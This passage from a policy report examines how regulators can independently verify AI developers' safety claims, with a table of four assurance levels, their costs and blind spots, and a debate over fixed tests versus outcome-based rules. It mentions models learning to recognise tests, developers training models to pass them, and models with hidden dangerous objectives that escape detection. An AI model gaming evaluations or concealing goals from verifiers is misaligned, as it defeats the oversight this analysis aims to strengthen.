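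Better detection does not always change behaviour. In the same model, some companies take precautions whoever checks them, because the danger to themselves is high enough. Others cut corners even under a good verifier, because the reward for speed is so large. Better verification deters only the companies in between, but it can still find mistakes and undeterred violations among the rest.

### Four levels of assurance

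A regulator also has to decide how deeply to check. Brundage and colleagues set out four assurance levels, each combining several methods. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Rough cost | What it can find | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between paperwork and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
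| Moderate | $1 million or more | Careless practice and selective reporting of test results | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| High | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undeclared training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties |
| Very high | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | New ways to evade the checks, and unknown flaws in cryptography |

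The estimates may be low. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 in API credits alone.

Tests of whether a model helps with attacks can begin at the limited level, since the verifier mainly needs the model and a version without safeguards. Checking that a filter runs on every channel takes at least a moderate audit, and even then the auditor sees only a sample of the company's systems. A regulator that suspects deliberate false reporting or undeclared training needs the high level, which requires continuous monitoring and an auditor paid by someone other than the developer.

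At any level, the findings should expire when the facts behind them change. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the model, safeguards and form of release it covers, and to lapse automatically after a material change. If Anthropic had held a certificate covering the filter on its feedback platforms, switching off the filter would have ended the certificate, provided the auditor learned of the change.

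At the very high level, several independent teams would inspect buildings at short notice, tamper-evident logs would cover the company's infrastructure, and specialists would take apart sample chips to look for hidden changes. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought this might be possible by late 2027 with significant investment. That looks optimistic beside the estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take up to four years to develop, plus four more to deploy.

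The very high level is designed to establish whether a company is telling the truth about what it did, but an honest company may still have trained a model with a dangerous goal that no existing test can find. More access and better logs wouldn't remove that gap, because it comes from what scientists don't know. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques as a remaining gap at the high level, but don't list them among the things that the very high level misses.

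### Should the law fix the method or the outcome?

Lawmakers could write the test into law, or they could state the result they want and let verifiers decide how to check it.

China has gone furthest towards setting a fixed test. Its technical standard requires a model to refuse a minimum share of dangerous questions and no more than 5 percent of the questions it should answer. The second limit prevents a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything. Developers know what they have to do, and officials can compare companies' results. Hadfield and Clark accept that such rules give clear guidance, but note that the rules' effect on quality and cost is unknown.

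Without a fixed method, two companies with the same duty may face very different checks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) treats this as a central risk in applying the law, and proposes a shared list that links each legal requirement to ways of verifying it. Studies of AI audits have found significant inconsistency and limited technical depth, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information.

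The main objections to fixed tests are that they go out of date and that developers can train models to pass them. Hadfield and Clark add that only a market for better methods will attract enough investment to keep up with AI.

They would therefore have government set the required outcome and let verifiers choose how to test for it. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* supports the same division of labour, with verifiers examining models "using their own tools and methods". A verifier could then drop a test as soon as models learned to recognise it.

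A rule that requires an outcome is only useful if someone can tell whether a company has achieved it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that risk-based regulation is incomplete without a measurable definition of risk. This objection is serious for bioweapons, theft and hidden objectives, where the outcome may stay invisible until a disaster. A verifier that is paid by the company it checks and free to choose its methods could pick a cheap one and not be found out for years.

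California has moved within months between setting standards for verifiers and letting them propose their own methods. A June 2026 draft of SB 813 would have had a state commission publish minimum and advanced standards for auditors. The law that passed in September lets verifiers propose their own methods, but the recommendations Governor Newsom announced in November would have the state set baseline standards. Dario Amodei has called for mandatory outside tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. His proposal would specify which risks a verifier must examine but leave the choice of methods open.

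Fixed methods suit false reporting and undeclared training, because repeating a sample of tests, keeping records and comparing declared work with electricity use won't go out of date quickly. A fixed test can also work for discrimination, once legislators or courts have decided which differences matter. The best methods for finding hidden objectives and weak safeguards change quickly, so verifiers need the freedom to replace them.

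That freedom is safer if the state measures how many planted faults the verifiers find. The law could set a minimum detection rate and let verifiers choose how to reach it. It would also have to specify the things that verifiers can't obtain through ingenuity, including access to the developer's systems, the records the developer must keep, and the state's right to see an unredacted report.
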